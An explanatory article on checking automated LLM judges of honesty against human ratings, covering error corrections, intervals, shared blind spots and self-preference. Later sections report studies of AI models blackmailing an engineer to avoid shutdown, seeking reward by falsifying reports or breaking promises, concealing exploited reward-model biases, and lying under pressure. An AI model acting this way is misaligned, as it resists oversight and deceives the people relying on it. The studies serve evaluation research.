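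Suppose the scorer has flagged 200 of 1,000 replies. Human raters check 100 of the flagged replies and 100 of the other 800, and they find 57 dishonest replies in the first group and 4 in the second. Each flagged reply in the sample represents 2 replies and each unflagged one represents 8, so the scorer caught an estimated 114 dishonest replies and missed 32. That puts its catch rate at 114 of 146, or 78%, which is a better estimate than the unweighted 57 of 61, or 93%.

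The sample has to cover every model because models can be dishonest in different ways. A scorer that does well on a model that invents facts may do badly on one that leaves facts out. Having several people rate each reply shows how far they agree, which the tester will need to know when she decides whether the scorer is good enough.

She should set aside whole questions rather than single replies. If five models answered the same question about the laptop, all five replies belong in the same part. Otherwise the scorer could do well on the test because it has already seen a nearly identical reply. She also cannot test the scorer on replies that guided the writing of the rubric, as OpenAI's reference responses did.

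### Showing the scorer rated examples

The simplest adjustment is to put human-rated examples in the scorer's instructions. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) did this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* to study whether chatbots keep up a requested style, such as sarcastic or cold, through a long conversation. Five people rated 36 replies, one for each combination of three styles, four subjects and three stages of a conversation. They used 7-point scales for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathic language and how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and gave a short reason for each rating.

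For each new reply, a program gave the scorer three of the rated replies, matched by style, subject and stage. These examples included all five people's ratings and reasons rather than an average, because the researchers considered disagreement informative. On a held-out set, the scorer's ratings correlated at 0.88 or higher with people's average ratings on four of the traits. On how humanlike the chatbot seemed, the correlation was 0.54, and the scorer was off by two points on average.

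All 36 replies came from one model, DeepSeek-V3, but the scorer later rated 90,000 replies from that model and two others. The researchers hid the instructions that set each chatbot's style so that the scorer would judge only the reply, but the matched examples may still have influenced its ratings. A scorer given three sarcastic replies with high ratings for harm has some reason to rate the next reply as harmful too. Matching examples by model could similarly bias the scorer toward rating one model's replies as dishonest.

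A related problem is that examples can bias a scorer toward one verdict, so *Autorubric* balances them between passes and failures. In its test on students' chemistry answers, five examples raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts and made 32 others wrong.

As Huynh and colleagues found with essays, examples can help one scorer and harm another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested whether automated scorers given four examples each could replace human raters. When the task was to assess the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, the examples raised the average share of human raters that Gemini 1.5 Flash could replace from 2% to 61%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 55% to 3%.

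### Translating the scorer's scores

A tester can also leave the scorer alone and translate its scores into human ones. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge for this. It assumes that people have an underlying opinion of each response, *z*(people), and that the scorer's opinion is a distorted version of it:

*z*(scorer) = β*z*(people) + γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + …

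Here β is how strongly the automated scores follow the human ratings. Each *x* is a feature of the response, such as its length, and each γ is how far that feature shifts the automated score away from the human ratings.

To fit the model, the tester first finds how likely the scorer is to give each score, either from the scorer's output probabilities or by running it many times (Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 runs). She then converts those probabilities into *z*(scorer). Finally, she uses the human ratings to estimate β, the γs and the points at which people switch from one score to the next. For example, the scorer might give the laptop reply a 30% chance of being dishonest. If people called half of all such replies dishonest, Bridge would raise the figure to about 50%.

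Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six scorers on two datasets, using between 20 and 320 human-rated examples. Even without features, it predicted human ratings better than the scorers' own probabilities did. With features added, they found that the scorers gave longer responses lower scores than people did, and gave less weight to creativity and more to bold text. On technical questions the differences weren't statistically significant, though that sample was smaller. Bridge can give misleading results if its assumptions are wrong or if the tester leaves out a feature that matters.

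Quantile matching is simpler because it needs only the number of times people and the scorer gave each score. It replaces each of the scorer's scores with the human score at the same rank:

new score = *F*⁻¹(people) [*F*(scorer) (old score)]

*F* is the share of replies with a given score or lower, and *F*⁻¹ turns that share back into a score. Suppose people and a strict scorer rate the same 100 replies for honesty from 1 to 5.

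| Score | Scorer | People | Scorer, running total | People, running total | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 95 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The scorer gave 40 replies a 2 or lower, and people gave 40 replies a 3 or lower, so a 2 becomes a 3.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods of adjusting scores, using four scorers and five datasets with 5-point scales. A version of quantile matching that updates with each new human rating ranked first overall, reducing the typical error by about 31%, to 0.53 points. For the methods that learn gradually, the error after 200 rated examples was typically 5% to 6% above the method's lowest, and after 100 it was about 9% above. However, rescaling on few labels can do harm.

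None of this improved how the scorers ranked responses. The typical rank correlation with people was 0.494 before and after adjustment. If the strict scorer gives an honest reply a 2 and a dishonest one a 4, quantile matching turns these into a 3 and a 5, and the dishonest reply still scores higher. Quantile matching would even produce nearly the right spread of scores for a scorer that scored at random. A tester who only wants to rank models should therefore not expect much from it.

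Results depended more on the dataset than on the method. The methods did worst on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric, although Bridge had improved scores on the same benchmark. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting each task or trait separately, so honesty and fairness scores would each need their own set of human ratings.

### Training a soft prompt

With enough human ratings, a tester can train a soft prompt to go before the text being scored. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and a soft prompt is a short series of such lists that don't correspond to actual words. A program adjusts the numbers in the soft prompt until the scores come closer to the human ratings, without changing the model itself. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which many commercial services don't offer.

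Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts on conversations with online shops' chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers used 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing. Soft prompts improved agreement with the human ratings for all four models and on all three traits. The best of these, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched the human ratings more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did with the ordinary rubric.

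Some of the gains were very large because the models started so low. On bias, the smallest Qwen model's alpha rose from −0.76 to 0.75. Before training, the Qwen models had given nearly every reply a very low score for bias and toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, using 5 to mean toxic when it meant polite. Reversing its scores alone would have raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

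Clearer instructions fixed much of this without any training. When Qwen 3.5 9B got the longer guidelines written for the human raters, its alpha on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76. Soft prompts did even better, but a tester should try the longer guidelines before paying for thousands of ratings. The published gains are also slightly overstated, because the researchers trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test replies. On a different set of toxic texts, the best alpha was 0.62 and the next best was 0.41.

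| Method | Human ratings in the study | What the tester needs from the scorer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated examples (Reani and colleagues) | 36 replies, five people each | Room in its instructions | Correlation with people of 0.88 to 0.97 on four traits and 0.54 on the fifth |
| Bridge (Maia Polo and colleagues) | 20 to 320 examples | Probabilities, or many repeated runs | Better predictions of human ratings |
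| Quantile matching (Subasic and colleagues) | 100 to 200 examples come close to the best result | Scores only | Error about 31% lower, ranking unchanged |
| Soft prompts (Janusko and colleagues) | 9,615 replies, three people each | Access to its inner workings | Higher alpha for every model and trait |

### When a plain rubric does better

More elaborate adjustments can make a scorer worse. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing a scorer. The simplest put the whole rubric into a single request. In the other four, a model rewrote the rubric, the scorer checked a list of items one by one, a program split the rubric into weighted criteria, or another program tuned the wording. The researchers compared the scores with expert grades for school essays, two kinds of biology task, and responses to harmful requests.

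The plain rubric was the most reliable overall. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the plain rubric, 44% with the rewritten one and 47% with the tuned wording. The effect of tuning was also unpredictable, since GPT-4.1 mini's error after the same process was only 12%.

The automatic tuning had used examples that one model wrote and another graded. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned instructions fitted those examples too closely and so worked badly on real responses. If they are right, model-written examples are a poor substitute for human ratings, though much cheaper.

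The study also had three non-experts grade essays and three grade biology answers. GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric came closer to the expert grades than they did, by 3 percentage points on essays and 1.5 on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. It also cost less than a thousandth as much. With so few people, this is only a rough sign that an automated scorer can replace non-experts, and none of the tasks concerned honesty or fairness.

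### Comparing the scorer with a human rater

To judge how well an automated scorer matches people, a tester needs to know how well people match each other. In Reani and colleagues' study, the scorer's harm ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings, while the average correlation between two people was 0.85. The scorer's higher figure doesn't show that it did better than a person, because the scorer was compared with the average of five people's ratings, which is easier to match than one person's.

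A fairer comparison is with how well one rater's scores correlate with the average of the other four. If every pair of raters has the same correlation *r*, that correlation should be about *r*√(4/(1 + 3*r*)).

| Trait | Two people | One person and the average of four others (estimated) | Scorer and the average of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Negative emotion | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
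| Inappropriateness | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Seeming humanlike | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

By this measure, the scorer was about as good as a person at rating empathic language, slightly worse on the next three traits, and much worse at rating how humanlike the chatbot seemed. People also disagreed with each other about that last trait, but that doesn't fully explain the scorer's poor result.

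Calderon and colleagues formalize this kind of comparison as the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 rated items. The tester leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the scorer each agree with the other raters.

Suppose three people and a scorer label 100 replies from the shop's assistant. The tester leaves out the first person and compares how well that person and the scorer each agree with the other two people. The scorer and the first person tie on 80 replies, the scorer does better on 8, and the person does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the scorer is at least as good on 88% of replies and the person on 92%, which puts the scorer 4 points behind.

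Because human raters cost more than an automated scorer, Calderon and colleagues let the scorer do slightly worse than a person. They suggest an allowance of 10 points for ordinary online workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. A statistical test then checks whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than the allowance. In this example, it is reliably smaller than 20 points (*p* < 0.001) but not 10 (*p* ≈ 0.09). The tester repeats this for each rater, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the scorer if it passes against at least half of the raters. The same labels could therefore justify replacing experts but not online workers, because experts cost more and so the scorer gets a larger allowance.

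Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions. But a model could pass on one trait and fail on a closely related one. When scoring emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine traits. The tester therefore has to run the test separately for each trait.

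When violations are rare, a scorer that catches none of them can pass the test. If 5% of replies are dishonest and each person is right 90% of the time, two people agree on 82% of replies. A scorer that labels every reply honest agrees with each of them on 86%, so it looks better than a person. Something like this may have happened with a dataset of news summaries, where the model that correlated least with people (0.12) also most often did at least as well as a randomly chosen person. Calderon and colleagues partly attribute this to unbalanced labels and offer a version of the test that allows for them. The tester should also report what share of violations the scorer catches.

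*AltRA-Test* (2026) instead checks whether a panel that includes the scorer agrees about as well as an all-human panel. It recommends always reporting how well the human raters agreed with each other, because if they hardly agreed, passing the test doesn't show that the labels mean anything. It also warns that the test can't detect mistakes the scorer shares with people.

### Correcting the result for the scorer's errors

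Even a good scorer makes mistakes, and they usually don't cancel out. Suppose the scorer catches 80% of dishonest replies, correctly clears 90% of honest ones, and flags 20% of all replies from a model. If θ is the true share of dishonest replies, the flagged replies consist of 80% of the dishonest ones and 10% of the honest ones:

0.20 = 0.80θ + 0.10(1 − θ)

Solving this gives

θ = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70,

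or about 14%. In a batch of 1,000 replies, about 143 would be dishonest. The scorer would catch 114 of them and wrongly flag 86 of the 857 honest ones, which makes 200 flags in all. A tester who reported the raw figure of 20% would make the model look considerably less honest than it is.

In general, if *p* is the share of replies flagged, *s* is the share of dishonest replies caught (sensitivity) and *c* is the share of honest replies cleared (specificity), then

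θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for LLM judges. Here, it estimates the share of replies that the human raters would call dishonest, so any error in their ratings remains in the estimate.

The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, measures how well the scorer separates dishonest replies from honest ones. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses. In the example it is 0.7, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes an error of about 1.4 points in the result. If it were 0.1, the same error would become 10 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the scorer does better than random guessing.

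The formula can also give impossible answers. A scorer that wrongly flags 10% of honest replies should flag at least about 10% of all replies. If it flagged only 8%, the estimate would be −3%. The likely causes are chance or a poor estimate of the scorer's error rates, so the tester should check more honest replies before concluding that the model is never dishonest.

### Why each model needs its own check

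Suppose the scorer also flags 20% of a second model's replies but catches only 60% of its dishonest ones, perhaps because this model misleads people by leaving things out. It still clears 90% of the honest replies. The estimate for the second model is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%.

The models have the same raw score, but the first is dishonest in about 14% of its replies and the second in 20%. A tester who had checked the scorer only on the first model would have used 80% for both and called them equally honest.

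She could even rank the models in the wrong order. If the scorer flagged 18% of the second model's replies, correcting that figure with the scorer's error rates on the first model would give about 11%, making the second model look better than the first. Using the scorer's error rates on the second model would give 16%, which is worse than the first model's rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. The test compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check each estimate against the truth. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts on both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points.

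The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, scoring 0.09 and 0.38 respectively on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a shared correction for both models hides this difference and then magnifies the resulting error. Fiedler recommends publishing these figures for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the figures are low or far apart. A shared correction can still mislead when the figures are similar. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's figures for them were not clearly different, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind.

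### Giving an interval

The corrected figure is uncertain both because the scorer judged a limited number of replies and because people checked only some of them. The bootstrap is a common way to account for both. The tester draws new samples at random from the rated replies and from the scored replies, allowing repeats, and recalculates the corrected figure. She does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

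*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, uses this method. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the sample of papers and varying the two error rates. They acknowledge that they had to assume these rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

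For the shop's assistant, suppose the 80% comes from 50 dishonest replies, the 90% from 100 honest ones and the 20% from 1,000 scored replies. The 95% interval around 14% then runs from roughly 6% to 23%. With a check of the same size, the second model's interval runs from about 8% to 32%. The difference between the models could range from 9 points in the second model's favour to 20 points against it, so the tester can't yet say which is more honest. If both models answered the same questions, she should use the same redrawn questions for both in each round, so that a hard question affects both models.

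About three-quarters of the uncertainty in the first model's figure comes from the check on honest replies. Most replies are honest, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Checking 400 honest replies instead of 100 would narrow the interval to 9–20%, while checking 200 dishonest replies instead of 50 would hardly change it. A tester who spends nearly all her budget on suspected violations would therefore get a precise estimate of the less important error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a method for dividing the ratings between the two groups that makes the interval as short as possible.

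### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human ratings and uses the scorer only to improve them. Suppose people rate a random 200 of a model's 10,000 replies and call 30 of them dishonest, or 15%. The scorer flags 22% of those 200 replies but only 20% of all 10,000. The random sample probably contained slightly more dishonest replies than usual, so the tester should lower the human figure a little:

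estimate = 15% + λ(20% − 22%)

The weight λ depends on how useful the scorer is. For a scorer that catches 80% of dishonest replies and clears 90% of honest ones, the best value here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 14%. The 95% interval shrinks from about 5 points on either side to about 4. The scorer's 10,000 verdicts narrow the interval about as much as 115 more human ratings would.

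If the scorer were no better than guessing, λ would fall to about zero and the tester would be left with the human result. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable in the same situation. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that prediction-powered inference used the data more efficiently on yes/no questions.

The method needs a random sample of human-rated replies from each model, or a weighted sample if the tester deliberately added suspected violations. If the tester uses one model's ratings for another, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates. It also can't fully make up for a poor scorer. In Fiedler's biology comparison with Mistral Large as the judge, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each model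 gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

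## Checking that the scorer still measures the virtue

A tester who corrects for a scorer's errors assumes that the scorer still makes the same kinds of mistakes as when people checked it. That can stop being true once a company trains its model on the scores. Some testers skip most of the human ratings because several LLM judges agree, which is risky if the judges all make the same mistakes.

### Judges with the same blind spot

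Suppose 20 of 100 replies from the shop's assistant are dishonest. Ten contain false statements and ten leave out an important fault. Five LLM judges all catch the false statements and miss the omissions. They agree on every reply, but their majority vote misses half of the dishonest ones. Adding fifty more judges of the same kind would still miss the omissions.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 42 judges, 27 of which were trained or adjusted versions of other models. Its most useful data are 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, because three people independently rated each answer. Five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated the same answers on three criteria. Only task quality, meaning whether the answer meets the task's requirements, could be checked objectively. The table gives the average correlation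 between two raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But the correlation between a judge and a person was only 58% to 66% of the correlation between two people, compared with 88% on task quality. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. In some health care examples, they rewarded medical completeness, while people gave more weight to cost and emotional reassurance.

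Comparing the judges with the average of the three people would have hidden some of this. On task quality, the correlation would have risen from 0.418 to 0.519, and the judges would have appeared to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore leave out one person at a time, then compare that person and each judge with the average of the other two. They express each correlation *r* as an angle θ, where

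cos θ = |*r*|.

An angle of 0° means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 90° means that they are unrelated. On task quality, the judges averaged 60.7° and the people 56.4°. Averaging the scores of two judges lowered the angle to 55.5°, slightly better than a single person. On hallucinations, the judges started at 73.1° and the people at 63.8°. Averaging all five judges lowered the angle to 65.5°, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only 64.6°, still slightly worse than a single person. Even this comparison favors the judges, because it sets the average of many against one person.

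The study has only one objective criterion, and the size of the problem varied a lot by language. In Telugu, judges agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Still, the study is a good reason not to substitute agreement between models for agreement with people. Han and Kim's experiment supports the same conclusion, since a rewritten rubric brought judges closer together but not clearly closer to people.

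Adjusting the scores afterwards may not help. On a second set of answers, about health, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict human scores from each judge's scores. With fewer than about 40 to 80 human-rated items, this lowered the correlation with human scores. For one of the two judges, the adjusted scores never did better than the original ones. The judges' scores were so weakly related to the human scores that a line fitted to a few items could easily slope the wrong way. Showing a judge human-rated examples worked better, but the correlation still reached only 0.184. A tester with 30 human ratings should probably use a few as examples and the rest to check the scorer.

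### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also have a bias that the other judges don't share. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

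If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference score is 2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just for writing good answers.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol), with an average of 1.22. The average was about the same without a rubric (1.26), and revealing the models' names reduced it slightly. Hiding the names is therefore a weak safeguard, perhaps because each model favours the style or kind of evidence it tends to use.

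A judge's apparent bias toward its own answers also depends on whether testers compare scores or ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. The scores alone would have suggested that it underrated itself. Neither comparison can show which judge is right, since a model might correctly credit a merit that the other seven miss. A review by physicians could help settle that, but Ansari and colleagues had not finished theirs.

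*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. The researchers measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion. On instructions of this kind, 11 of 12 judges did this more often with their own outputs, though the difference was statistically clear for only two. On computer code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio fell to between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared code that was about equally hard to judge.

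On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 favored its own replies by over 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model favored its own by nearly 11. These figures were measured against a majority vote of five models, not human ratings. Criteria that describe a fault were more prone to this bias than criteria that describe a merit, which is another reason to ask whether a reply mentions every known drawback rather than whether it leaves one out.

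The Llama models showed no favouritism on the medical conversations, and Mukherjee and colleagues found none in the two model families they could test. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found favouritism in judges that handle images as well as text, with signs that some also favour other models from their own family. The problem is common enough that a company should not rely on its own model to compare its products with a rival's.

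Using a panel of judges from different companies reduces the bias. If one of five judges gives its own model 10 extra points, the average rises by only 2. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The tester could exclude each judge's score for its own model, but then different panels would score different models, and one panel might be stricter.

### When a company trains on the score

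A scorer that was accurate last month can become misleading without changing. Suppose it catches 90% of the shop assistant's dishonest replies and never flags an honest one. In the few it misses, the assistant says that the laptop "can get warm". The company then uses the scores as a reward in training, and the assistant learns to say this more often.

| In 100 replies | Before training | After training |
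|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 70 |
| Dishonest, and the scorer catches it | 18 | 2 |
| Dishonest, and the scorer misses it | 2 | 28 |
| Share that passes | 82% | 98% |

The score rises by 16 points while honesty falls by 10. Correcting the new score with the old catch rate would give 0.02 / 0.90, or about 2% dishonest replies, when the true figure is 30%. Only new human ratings, including ratings of replies that passed, would reveal the change.

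Training can also improve behaviour on a test without improving it elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs.

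The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and its rate of misbehaviour fell to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

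Training worked better when the data was less like the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the test dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and led to the least overall misbehaviour in an older version of the audit. The improvement is more convincing because the data gave the model little chance to learn the test. But the audits were also automated, so they may miss some kinds of misbehaviour.

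### Models that learn to please the grader

In training, a model may learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) will reward, which is more general than learning to pass one test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards honesty.

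The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by making copies of a model and training each copy on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewarded honesty while OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The other learned the reverse. They then compared how often each copy was honest:

grader gap = honesty when the grader rewards it − honesty when only the leadership wants it.

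If the first copy were honest 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that was honest regardless of who wanted it, but also for one that was always dishonest. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might act as if everyone else liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In initial tests on harmless choices of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more often. They then tested honesty in two scenarios. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it couldn't finish without the tool. In the other, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both, the early version's honesty depended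 only a little on what it thought the grader rewarded, while the late version's depended on it heavily.

The run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. The method passed some sensible checks. On one coding choice, the gap was 86 points for a model that another research group had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each one favoured. In a forum discussion, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the method could also be used to study sycophancy, though they had not explored this much.

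A high honesty score may be misleading, because a reward-seeking model may do well on any test it recognises as a test of honesty. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model could do well on those too.

Even a scorer that has never been used in training should come with a warning that it may stop measuring the virtue once developers optimize for it. The forum study *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tried about a dozen designs for a judge of truth-seeking, which it describes as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. The judge looked for three failings: hiding conceptual confusion, trying too hard not to offend, and repeating common wisdom. The best design used a debate and three human-rated examples, and its scores correlated at 0.595 with people's. The study says it is unclear whether this would hold "under optimization pressure",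 meaning once developers try to raise the score. A correlation of about 0.6 leaves plenty of room for a model to raise its score in ways that people don't value. The figure may also be slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of many designs.

### From good behaviour to a disposition

Even if nobody has trained on the test and the scorer matches people well, the assistant may be honest only in the situations tested. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that good behaviour in training does not always determine how a model behaves in new situations. Two models received identical training in good behaviour after earlier training on documents about different sets of values. They then generalised differently, each in line with the documents it had read.

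The forum study found a similar gap between parts of truth-seeking. When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. These models seem able to have one part of a single virtue without the others, whereas McDowell thought that nobody could fully have one virtue without having them all.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a distinction between kinds of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards.

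A tester can apply the same idea to the shop's assistant by varying what the customer knows. If the assistant leaves out the overheating even when the customer says she has read about it, the omission looks like a habit. If it leaves out the overheating only when she seems unaware of it, the omission looks more like concealment. Both may mislead someone, but they give the tester different reasons to expect the assistant to do the same when it sells something else.

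The most direct check is to score the assistant on new scenarios. These should differ from the old ones in more than the product's name, or the assistant may treat them as the same test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes changes to a Llama model's internal processing that were meant to make it more honest. The best of three methods raised its score on a separate honesty test from 53.6% to 81.2%. The overall figure doesn't show that the gains were smaller on the kinds of scenario least like those the researchers had used to develop the method.

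The tester should also run a second judge from another company on some of the same replies. If the two judges rank the models differently, she shouldn't publish a ranking until people have looked at the disputed replies. Even if the judges agree, she still needs human ratings.

The tester should repeat the human audit whenever the model changes. If people check 100 random passing replies and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of passing replies could still be dishonest. That rate may be good enough for a small shop, but an assistant that has a million conversations a day could mislead many customers.

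### Testing the scorer on a dishonest model

A scorer used only on fairly honest models may be untested on persistent deception. The tester can train a copy of the assistant to hide faults whenever mentioning them would lose a sale, then check that the copy's score falls. If it doesn't, a high score for the real assistant is weak evidence that it is honest.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one such model, a copy of an earlier one that exploits the biases of the systems used to reward it and conceals that it does so. Four teams of people had investigated the original without being told its objective, and others can now try their own methods on the copy.

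Catching a model with planted dishonesty is only a minimum standard. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned an automatic response to the name. A scorer could catch that response and still miss a model that decides for itself when to mislead.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Asking the assistant in a fresh conversation whether the laptop overheats shows whether it had the information. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test with 1,500 examples. Each example has a factual claim and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to lie about it. The test works as follows:

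1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it says.
2. Ask it about the same fact three times without pressure, and twice more indirectly if the answer is yes or no.
3. Have an LLM judge work out which position each answer takes.
4. Count a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts a belief that it states consistently without pressure.

The test doesn't count a mistake as a lie. On 150 examples, its automated results matched the researchers' manual labels 86.4% of the time. The test also seems to separate honesty from knowledge. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

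In 2025, the share of examples on which models lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Honesty scores have since risen a long way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's published tests, gives MASK honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview rejected false premises only 80.0% of the time on another of Anthropic's honesty tests, so its MASK score alone would give too good an impression of its honesty.

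The same answers can also produce very different MASK scores. Ren and colleagues define honesty as the share of examples without a lie, which counts evasive answers as honest and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%. None of their models openly told the truth in more than 46% of cases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts only honest answers, not evasive ones, and reports about 45% for most of the models it compares and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It also found that scores fell when the judge considered the final response without the reasoning before it. Readers need to know which rule each tester used before they can compare these figures with Anthropic's.

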